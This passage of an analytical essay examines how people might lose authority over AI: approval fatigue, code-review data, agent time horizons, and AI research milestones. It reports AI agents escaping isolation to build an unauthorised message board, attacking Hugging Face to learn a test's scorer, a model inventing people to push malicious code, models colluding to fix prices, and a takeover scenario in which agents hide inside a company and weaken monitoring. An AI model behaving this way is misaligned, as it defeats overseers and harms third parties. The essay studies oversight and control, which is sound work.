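AI chains will probably be harder to halt, though. An order to trade contains little more than what to buy or sell, how many and at what price, so an exchange can define trouble in advance. That is harder with prompts, because a prompt can contain almost any request. Every E-mini order also went through one exchange, where a five-second pause could stop them all. Agents that belong to different firms can prompt one another through many separate services, with no central exchange to pause.

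### The four decisions that people still make

In most of these chains, people still set the goal, pay for the work, accept or reject the result, and decide when to stop. AI has already taken over parts of this. Osmani's loop picks its own tasks each morning, within a purpose he gave it. Claude Code has a command that keeps an agent working until a condition holds, such as every test passing. The user writes the condition, but a separate small model judges whether the agent has met it. Ronacher describes teams in which one machine proposes a repair, another reviews it, and the repair sometimes goes into the main program without human supervision. At Bun, a program searches for bugs around the clock and Claude drafts the fixes, but people review them.

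Cutting off funding is a cruder control than reviewing the work, but it may be more durable. Whoever pays for the tokens can end a chain of prompts without understanding anything it has done. That would stop working if the agents earned their own revenue and bought their own computing power. If they also chose their goals, approved their own results and decided when to stop, the owner's wishes would no longer affect what happened.

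A ban on AI-to-AI prompting would not by itself stop people from losing authority. A firm could comply by paying a clerk to copy each prompt from one window to another without reading it. The clerk would send every instruction but decide nothing, and the firm could still hand all four decisions to AI. AI-to-AI prompting is therefore only a marker of the change. People lose authority when they give up the four decisions, which they can do one at a time. They will probably start with acceptance, because checking other people's work is tedious and checking a machine's work is more so.

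Chains could still make that loss harder to reverse. Ronacher asks what happens to a program that loops have written, reviewed and repaired if its owners lose access to the models, perhaps because of trade restrictions or unaffordable prices. By then they may not understand their own code well enough to maintain it. Sumner guarded against this by having Claude translate Bun so closely that anyone who understood the old Zig code could follow the new Rust, and he says his team finds the two very similar. A company that used the same loops without this precaution could end up with a program that none of its staff can read.

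Ronacher doubts that programmers can refuse to use loops, even if they dislike what loops do to their code, because attackers and security researchers will run them against everyone's software. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, make little use of AI in its core development as far as he knows, yet most of the bug reports that overwhelm them now come from AI. He expects they and others like them will need their own loops, if only to sort the reports.

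## Is it the moment human approval becomes a formality?

People could stop deciding what to accept without noticing, because they would still be signing. A recruiter reads a shortlist that an AI system drew up, a credit officer looks at a risk score, and a procurement director chooses from a ranked list of suppliers. Each approves the final decision, but as Tony Bader writes in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the software has already settled what deserves attention and which option comes first. The proposed turning point comes when such people still sign but no longer understand, check or refuse the proposals.

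Even a careful approver can lose control over most of a decision. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at RAND, uses the term "agenda control" for cases where an AI system has no vote but shapes the options people see. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and software passes five applications on to the recruiter. She makes a real choice among those five, but the software rejected the other 395, and she has no way of knowing whether the best applicant was one of them.

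### Four ways to stop checking

The simplest reason approval becomes a formality is that the user gets too many requests to read. If an agent asks its user to approve 200 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to read properly, the user needs 100 minutes, which is tedious but possible. At 1,000 actions it would take more than eight hours, so the user will either turn the requests off or start approving them without reading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this second response as approval fatigue.

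Agents' speed makes them hard to supervise even when there is less to approve. By the time a user has understood an agent's second step, the agent may have built eight more on top of it. Julien Danjou, a chief executive who runs between five and twenty agents on a busy day, writes in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck* that each one finishes within a couple of minutes and then needs a decision from him. He cites research finding that people need more than twenty minutes to return fully to a task after an interruption. When he has too many agents running, he forgets what the marketing agent was drafting and approves sales emails he hasn't really read.

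People may also accept advice because it came from a machine, which psychologists call automation bias. RBC-Ukraine's *Без "повстання машин"* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists made the right diagnosis about 80 percent of the time when the AI's suggestion was right, but less than 20 percent of the time when the experimenters deliberately supplied a false one. This is a third-hand press account, and the lowest figure may apply only to the less experienced doctors. Mitchell and colleagues add that people agree more readily with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own, and that they mistake fluent writing or a list of citations for a sign of accuracy.

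Loss of skill is slower. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: as a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared to take over when it fails. The endoscopists who got worse at finding adenomas after working with AI already had years of practice, but someone who learns a job by approving an agent's work may never learn enough to tell when to reject it.

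The errors that get through can be hard to see. Business Today's *As companies lean on AI, a Microsoft study flags a growing risk* (2026) describes a test in which 19 models edited documents from 52 professional fields. After 20 rounds, three of the best models of early 2026 had corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content. The errors were sparse but severe, such as a wrong number or a missing sentence. A careful reader could sometimes catch them, but someone skimming each version would probably miss them and approve it.

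### The case that oversight wears people out

In a position paper published in August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. They also think this damage could make the AI systems themselves worse. Developers often train and judge their systems by whether users approve of the results. A tired user approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, so a system trained on those approvals may learn to write more confidently and reveal less of what could be wrong.

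They propose remedies for both developers and employers. The approver can write down her own answer before seeing the agent's. The agent can finish a whole unit of work and submit it for one review instead of sending her dozens of small requests, while automatic checks handle anything that needs no judgement. Employers can rotate staff, enforce breaks, make people do some of the work without AI, and bar anyone from approving work if they benefit from its acceptance. They can also plant known errors in an agent's output, and give an approver who misses them a rest or more training. Several of these measures work even when the approver's judgement is already failing, which makes them more promising than telling her to pay attention.

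The argument is plausible, but the paper contains no experiment. Much of its evidence comes from other activities, such as essay writing, where early research found weaker brain connectivity in people using AI. Some comes from developers' own accounts of how hard it is to stay attentive. This evidence doesn't show how quickly a competent overseer of agents gets worse, or whether she would recover after a month of doing the work herself. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility and have not tested their remedies together. They acknowledge that monitoring approvers is workplace surveillance and that users may dislike tools that make them think harder.

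One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives its user a page to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan. That is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

### Who reads the code?

The best measurements come from software, where companies record who approved what. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their output with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests (proposed changes to a program that colleagues can review before they go in). He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before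 and after starting to use AI, and accounted for wider trends using colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

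Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, although a cautious estimate attributes about a 1.5-fold increase to AI. More people at the company were also writing code, so the total volume of code grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

People did more real reviewing in total, even though they commented on a smaller share of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to the same dates, the number that people commented on rose from about 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

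The share of changes the company didn't merge rose from 9 to 15 percent, when it should have been close to zero if approval had become a pure formality. Developers may have abandoned some of those changes before anyone refused them, though. He and colleagues treat the merge rate as essentially flat, and reverts, in which developers undo a change after merging it, didn't become more common. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reverts don't measure slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain, and the merge rate is a weaker measure of quality once AI does much of the reviewing. Late in the study, the company also began to let software approve some changes automatically, without any human approval.

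This was one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, so other firms may see smaller changes. Findings from open-source projects are mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests from people working with AI closed without an explicit review. But in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the typical project reviewed almost every change before merging it, whether a person or an agent had written it. Projects that did skip reviews skipped them for 69 percent of agents' changes to tests but only 25 percent of agents' bug fixes, so they seem to have been judging the risk.

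People also still argue with agents. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that pull requests from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments than those from human developers, although pull requests from all five merged faster. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, note earlier reports that projects merge AI-written changes less often than human ones. Across these projects as a whole, human approval hasn't become a formality.

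### Permission in advance

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but experienced users often change this setting. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive use of the tool. According to a summary by Cosmic, a software vendor, new users let Claude run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. These are shares of sessions, so they don't measure how many individual actions a person looked at.

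The longest unattended runs also grew. The duration that only one run in a thousand exceeded rose from just under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* describes a smooth rise across model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Users may also have been trusting Claude more or giving it bigger jobs.

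Experienced users have largely moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. They also interrupt Claude more often, as Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports, although The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the difference as small. These users may be saving their attention for moments when something looks wrong, which would be better oversight than approving every file, or they may be tired of the requests. On the most complex tasks, Claude stops to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026). Much of this oversight therefore depends on the agent asking when it should.

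A second Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* dates them to one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for exchanges that might distort a user's picture of reality, distort their value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage* gives the rates of severe potential for each as about 1 in 1,300, 1 in 2,100 and 1 in 6,000. In the whole sample, that would be roughly 1,150, 710 and 250 conversations.

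These rates are low, though they were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Sharma and colleagues measured the potential for harm, could not confirm what users later did, and studied chats rather than people supervising agents. But users tended to rate the affected conversations favourably at first, so a firm can't treat approvers' satisfaction as evidence that they are still thinking for themselves.

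The evidence is thinner outside software. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) summarises research by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on more than 20 companies in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. The group interviewed executives, managers and employees between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan. Workers who used AI spent more of their time supervising a process and less carrying it out, but the researchers found no consistent change in the skills that the jobs required. The supervisory role is evidently spreading to many kinds of work, but interviews are a poor way to find out whether the supervisors still catch mistakes.

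### Ten agents or ten thousand actions

In September 2026 Tom Davenport, an American writer on business technology, claimed in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that nobody can follow more than about ten agents. He calls agents the next big thing in AI in *We're Screwed If We Don't Stay in the Agentic AI Loop*, so he isn't hostile to them. Danjou's experience fits the claim, since he finds three or four agents pleasant and loses track somewhere beyond that. But ten can't be right for every job, because one agent that rewrites a payment system needs more attention than fifty that rename files.

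*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) offers indirect evidence from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap vanished after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people caused it. The contributors it classes as "fleet operators" had a much lower review rate. It fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent, or to around 40 percent in projects that were active throughout.

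The reply to Davenport is that overseers don't have to follow every agent, just as auditors don't read every invoice and airline pilots don't steer by hand for the whole flight. A few people can oversee a great deal of work if they check a random sample, leave routine faults to automatic tests, and personally read anything that could do serious harm. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory and describe oversight that includes watching an agent live, steering it, and auditing its work afterwards.

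Checking a random sample of agents' actions works well for finding common faults but badly for finding rare disasters. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions and a person carefully checks 300 of them at random. If 1 percent of the actions are wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one bad action is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. If only one action is wrong but it would ruin the company, the chance of finding it is 3 percent. Somebody therefore has to identify the dangerous actions in advance and make the agent stop before taking them.

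Many firms don't seem to do this. In a survey of 202 technology and security leaders, reported in IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*, only 34.2 percent checked an agent's authority at the moment it tried to act. Cequence, a security company with an interest in the problem, sponsored the survey. Still, the remedy is familiar. O'Reilly's *We All Built Agents. Nobody Built HR* points out that firms already get reliable results from unreliable people by limiting their access, monitoring their work and holding them accountable.

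Airlines pay pilots to rehearse emergencies in simulators, because watching an autopilot doesn't keep those skills alive. To keep human approval from becoming a formality, a firm that brought in agents to save on staff would likewise have to pay people to practise work that the agents normally do. It might also have to accept less output. Willison quotes the software writer Jon Udell, whose advice to developers with agents that produce unreviewable changes is "Don't do that." That is sound advice for a programmer who sets his own pace, but it would have been hard to follow at a company trying to double its pull requests.

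Another way past Davenport's limit is to let AI manage the agents. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, writes that he expected people to have to design teams of agents for some time, but AI has learned to organise them itself. A person could then follow one lead agent instead of ten. This only helps if the lead agent reports honestly, and a person who follows only that agent is less able to tell whether it does. One reader of Understanding AI goes further and predicts that once AI matches people at most things, everyone will prefer it for oversight as well. Human approval would then end openly rather than continue as a formality.

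### How to catch an empty approval

A low refusal rate is the obvious sign that human approval has become a formality, but it can also mean that the agent makes few mistakes. Suppose 10 percent of an agent's proposals are wrong, and the approver catches nine in ten of the bad ones and never refuses a good one. She refuses 9 percent of all proposals. A year later she refuses only 2 percent. If she still catches nine in ten bad proposals, the agent has improved so that only about 2.2 percent of its proposals are wrong, and she approves about two bad ones in every thousand proposals. If the agent is as bad as before, she now catches only one in five bad proposals and approves 80 bad ones in every thousand proposals.

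Her employer can distinguish these cases by planting known mistakes among the proposals. Out of 50, she should catch about 45 if she is still checking properly and about 10 if she isn't. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, and someone has to remove any she misses before they do harm. If her pay depends on the result, she may learn to look for the planted kind and neglect other mistakes.

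Other signs are easier to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviews that take no longer when the work gets harder, and approvers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Boudreaux would also track how widely an AI system's authority extends. None of these signs would show that the recruiter's software had rejected the best applicant. Someone would have to read a random sample of the 395 rejected applications to find that out.

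Preventing human approval from becoming a formality would change who decides, while banning AI-to-AI prompting would not. If approvers still understand what they sign and sometimes refuse, the firm's decisions still depend on them. Where approval was the main check, humans therefore lose relevance when it becomes a formality. But this is unlikely to happen at a single moment, because it happens one office at a time, and a tired approver may start checking properly again after a holiday.

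When approval becomes a formality, the change is also fairly easy to reverse at first. An employer who finds in the third month that staff are missing half the planted errors can give them less to approve or have them do some of the work again. After five years, an order to check properly might come too late, as it would for the bank that stopped hiring loan officers.

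## Is it the moment AI systems pursue long-run goals together?

An approver who has stopped reading can still take some comfort from the fact that a person asked for the work. The next candidate would remove that comfort, because AI systems would cooperate on goals that run far beyond any single task, and perhaps beyond anything a person requested. It combines four conditions, which can hold separately:

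1. Agents work for long stretches without help.
2. They coordinate without anyone telling them to.
3. They keep pursuing a goal after a restart.
4. They choose the goal.

A good building crew meets all but the last of these conditions. It works for months, divides up the tasks, and picks up on Monday where it stopped on Friday. This isn't alarming, because the client chose what to build. AI systems that worked this way would be very useful, but also dangerous if someone gave them a badly chosen goal. People would still make the decisions, though, unless the systems also chose the goals or people could no longer change the goals they had set.

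### How long a task can one agent finish?

The usual measure of duration is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, calculates it. METR pays skilled people to do a task and records how long they take. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simple form, the chance of success is

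*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

In May 2026 METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives its 80 percent horizon as 4 hours. If the 50 percent horizon were exactly 16 hours, *b* would be 1, and the model would finish a fifth of 64-hour tasks and about 9 percent of tasks that take a working month. Those last two estimates are too uncertain to rely on. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or longer.

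A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can run unattended, so the name is misleading. Agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since anyone could split them up. METR (2026) notes that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration. The best available measure therefore provides little evidence about whether agents can pursue a long project together.

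Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and biased. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyzes the 228 tasks statistically and finds that those lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This makes early progress look less impressive and recent progress look more impressive.

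In November 2026 METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. An agent would need this kind of judgement to choose its own long-run goals well, though it could choose badly and still pursue them.

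Results from real work are more modest than the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Using the same kind of data, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, and about 9 minutes at Google. The two sets of figures are compatible because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer.

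Errors build up over a long project. An agent that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes a 20-step project only about 1 percent of the time. If a second agent notices every failure and retries that step once, with the same chance of success, the project succeeds about 44 percent of the time. Agents that help one another could therefore finish projects that are too long for any of them alone.

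### Conventions and crowds

AI agents can reach agreement without being told to. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes an experiment in which groups of 24 to 200 copies of a language model played a naming game. The experimenters repeatedly paired copies at random, and each copy picked a name from the same list. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy could see only its own last few rounds and wasn't told that it belonged to a group. Whole groups still settled on one name, sometimes favouring a name for which single copies had shown no preference. In some cases, a small minority that stuck to another name could switch the entire group.

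The copies needed no leader, and testing each one separately would not have predicted the group's choice. But the experimenters supplied the goal of scoring points, and agreeing on a name is far from pursuing a long-run project together.

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum that opened in late January 2026, looked like a chance to watch this outside the laboratory. Only AI agents are supposed to post there, while people watch. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) records homepage totals of about 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, so at least 46 percent of the agents had never written a post. Agents wrote about their tasks and their owners, and some took up a mock religion called Crustafarianism. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) recounts that some observers called the forum a possible "liftoff" for AI agents.

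It's unclear how much of this the agents did on their own initiative. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the loop. But *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz, which called Moltbook a network "any human can control". Wiz found about 17,000 human owners behind 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each, and no reliable check that an agent's posts came from an AI. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that the public record can't separate what people prompted from what agents did by themselves. The same uncertainty applies to Crustafarianism.

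Even if the agents wrote everything unprompted, they didn't do much together, and millions of agents posting in the same place aren't necessarily pursuing any goal. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month. They responded strongly to social rewards, adopted each community's norms and enforced those norms on others, much as people do. But they showed little emotional reciprocity, rarely engaged in real dialogue, and often didn't behave like the characters they claimed to be. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* suggests that most of the interaction may be a thin imitation of human behaviour online, although it allows that agents might have very different social lives from ours.

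### A message board in July

Much better evidence of agents pursuing something together comes from an accident. In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent must break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reconstructs what happened. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task started an unauthorised message board and asked for help. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a public site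 where developers share AI models and data.

No person had made any of the agents a manager, but they organised themselves. One became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Agents that received assignments often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator, though with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 50 percent. The agents also developed conventions for shared work, such as HOLD, VETO and STOP.

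The investigators judged that most of the 700 agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. The agents could already produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they worried about the scoring because they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

This account has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact non-public information. They say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were each so long that the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Greenblatt (2026), summarising *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that OpenAI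 has also described unauthorised message boards from May onwards and a breach of its own systems that continued after 13 July. Both were outside the investigation's scope.

### Whose goal was it?

The simplest explanation is that the agents' goal came from the test. OpenAI had given them tasks, many of them impossible, and the agents kept looking for a way to pass. A reader of Ajeya Cotra's essay on the incident argues that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description, since sharing information and misleading the evaluator are useful to a system that is trying very hard to complete a task. Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. On this reading, the incident resembles Wiener's bottle factory, where the machine kept meeting its target long after this had stopped helping the owner.

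The agents' treatment of one another is harder to explain this way. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that they often helped other agents when doing so did nothing for their own tasks. Several ended their runs early, at the risk of failing, so that the rest could learn about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score wouldn't have done so, and OpenAI hadn't asked for this loyalty to the group. Training that rewards helping users may have led the agents to help one another too, or copies of a model may treat one another's tasks as their own, but nobody has tested either explanation.

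Joining the attack wasn't inevitable either. The LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes the reasoning of one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out. A LessWrong reader wanted the agent's name published so people could honour it.

On balance, the main goal still looks inherited, because without the test the agents would have had nothing to discuss on the message board. But the agents chose the intermediate goals, and those led to the damage. If OpenAI had succeeded in keeping the agents apart, each would probably have tried to cheat alone and achieved less, since the investigators found that the group reached milestones no single agent could have. Cooperation made the agents more dangerous but gave them no authority, since the same people would have decided what OpenAI's agents were for either way.

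A single agent can also act very differently from how people intended. Ethan Mollick describes in One Useful Thing how the UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a security challenge and internet access. The agent tried to get malicious code accepted into an unrelated piece of software, and invented several people to vouch for it. It did no harm, and the institute doesn't know whether the agent understood that the person it was pressuring was real.

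Cotra draws a much more alarming conclusion from the Hugging Face attack. To her, it feels more than halfway from the cheating that was public six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In her scenario, agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, recruit newer models as the company builds them, and weaken the monitoring that might find them. Meanwhile, the company hands over more of its work until the agents control the company. In her August 2026 essay, she expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months.

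One reader objected that most ways of seizing power wouldn't be available that soon. Another replied, fairly, that her six months covered only the hidden operation. Nobody can check her claim of "more than halfway", because nobody knows how far away the end is. Her point about future warnings is stronger. These agents made little effort to hide from people, and later groups might hide better, so an absence of incidents wouldn't prove much.

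### What survives a restart

Each ExploitGym agent could process only a limited amount of text before its run ended, but the projects continued. The agent that started the board passed its research to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, and that agent became the coordinator. Mollick notes that some agents left programs running to report on the scoring after their own runs ended, which could help only the other agents. Shared notes preserved the goal, much as a plain text file keeps Osmani's loop going from one morning to the next.

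A goal can also come back even if no notes survive. According to Mollick, agents had built a similar board in May. OpenAI erased it while rebuilding one of its services, without understanding what the agents used it for. In July, agents ran into impossible tasks again and built another. Similar models in a similar situation may find the same solution twice. If so, wiping the agents' memory won't prevent this, and developers have to change the training or the situation.

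Running a shop is a good test of steadier goals, because a shopkeeper has to pursue profit for months. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine with $500 and a daily fee to pay. Some models earned good money on average, but all of them had runs that failed when they forgot orders or misread delivery dates. Running out of memory didn't explain the failures. One agent decided to close its business, found that it was still paying the fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime. At a shop in Anthropic's office, the AI shopkeeper Claudius and its AI manager, Seymour Cash, sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence".

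These were early models, and later ones have pursued their goals more single-mindedly. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices in a version of the simulation with competing shopkeepers. The prompt told it to maximise its bank balance but didn't suggest a cartel.

In all these trials, people wrote the goal into the prompt and could rewrite it. An agent that still pursues profit after a restart because that goal is in its prompt is doing what its owner wants. It would be worrying if an agent kept pursuing the old goal after its owner changed the prompt, but the shop trials didn't test for that.

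### A language nobody can follow

In interviews in 2024, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, described agents that work together and eventually develop their own language. Once people can't understand what the agents are saying to each other, he argued, they should unplug the computers.

This is useful as a warning because people can decide on it beforehand, without agreeing on what intelligence is or when a machine has a goal. But overseers need to be able to read what agents write. The Hugging Face investigators could reconstruct the agents' motives only because the messages and reasoning were mostly legible.

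That legibility is also the main problem with Schmidt's signal, because it would not have appeared at any point during the attack. One message the investigators reproduce is a long string of capitals, underscores and technical names that few people would know, but it is recognisably a request for help in English. The agents organised all their projects in language of this kind. People could have read the messages, but they didn't know they needed to. The agents sent 70,000 messages in less than a week, and reading them at 30 seconds each would take one person 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks.

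The signal would also produce false alarms. Computers have always exchanged data that people can't read without software. In 2017, two negotiating programs at Facebook drifted into garbled English because they hadn't been rewarded for staying intelligible, and the researchers changed the training. A rule that shut down all unintelligible communication would have to exempt so much ordinary traffic that agents could disguise their messages as exempt traffic.

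A better version of the rule would require developers to keep agents' messages readable and have a person, or at least independent software, read a sample. Agents that kept escaping this check would still be unplugged. But this rule is for routine supervision and doesn't identify a moment when people lose control.

### General intelligence from many agents

If agents cooperate well enough, they might be able to do things together that none of them can do alone. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) define artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as a system that can do any task people routinely do. They suggest that it could first appear as a patchwork of many more limited agents. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could coordinate the work while a second found the company's filings, a third extracted the figures and a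 fourth analysed them.

Tomašev and colleagues make a mainly economic argument. The best model is too expensive for most jobs, so firms buy cheaper specialised models, and shared technical standards let these models find and hire one another. As the connections get cheaper, the network grows. General intelligence might then accumulate gradually, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinator. They say there may be no clear moment when it arrives, and that people may not recognise it immediately. They would look for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. The ExploitGym agents did a little of this, but only in one narrow field.

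People could be part of such a patchwork without any authority over it. The agents might hire them for specialised or physical jobs while setting all the objectives themselves. Tomašev and colleagues would still count this as AGI in a weaker sense. The attendants who restock shelves for Luna at Andon Market are in a similar position, except that people gave Luna its objective.

Whether the patchwork works depends on how different the agents are. Suppose a job needs ten skills and an agent has an 80 percent chance of having each one. A single agent has all ten with probability 0.8^10, or about 11 percent. Five agents with independent strengths would cover all ten with probability (1 − 0.2^5)^10, or about 99.7 percent, if the work always reached the right agent. Five copies of one model would share the same gaps, so their chance would still be 11 percent. Tomašev and colleagues count it as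 an advantage that agents may be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work at cross purposes, but copies would also add no skills that a single agent lacks.

Better individual models could also make the patchwork unnecessary. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models had time horizons below three hours on software tasks. Within six months, METR's highest measurement had passed 16 hours. If that trend continues, one model may become general before any network does. Networks also use a lot of tokens and can lose the original intent whenever one AI hands work to another.

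A sceptic could add that companies have always done what none of their employees could do alone, and nobody treats the first company as the end of human relevance. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because a company needs its employees, who can refuse, resign or report it to the police. A network of agents may need few people or none, so it could become as capable as a large company without anyone having that kind of influence over it.

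Tomašev and colleagues would keep agents in insulated markets, with trading rules, monitoring, and human checks before anything affected the outside world. They don't expect any single measure to be enough. The Hugging Face attack supports this view, because OpenAI had insulated its agents too.

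## Is it the moment AI can build and sustain itself without people?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face relied on people to train their models, make their chips and supply their electricity. As long as AI depends on people for these things, people can withhold them. Two of the proposed turning points would end that dependence. AI systems might do the research that produces their successors, and they might eventually run the mines, factories and power stations that keep them going.

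### Six milestones

Forecasts of these events differ partly because people define them differently. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in an essay for Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, that changing the definition can easily double or triple a short forecast. She defines her own milestones by asking what would happen to a sector's output if nobody could work in it. If all the farmers stopped working, their tractors and combine harvesters would sit idle, and people would starve just as their ancestors would have. She argues that in every major sector, removing the people has always meant losing all of the output.

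That could change in three stages:

- Adequacy comes when the machines can just barely produce something without people.
- Parity comes when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people.
- Supremacy comes when removing the people would raise output, as it already would in chess.

Suppose an AI company's researchers and AI systems together produce 100 units of progress a year. Cotra thinks that if the researchers left today, the AI systems would get stuck and progress would fall to 0 within weeks. At adequacy, it might fall only to 5. Now suppose the researchers would produce 40 units without AI. The company reaches parity when its AI systems would produce more than that without the researchers, say 45. At supremacy, the AI systems would produce more than 100 by themselves, because working with people would hold them back more than it helped.

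People still matter a great deal at parity, since they raise output from 45 to 100. A company could also reach parity without any improvement in its AI, if its researchers lost some of their skill. Suppose they could once produce 60 by themselves, but now manage only 40 because they have got out of the habit of writing code. AI systems that still produce 45 by themselves would now outproduce them.

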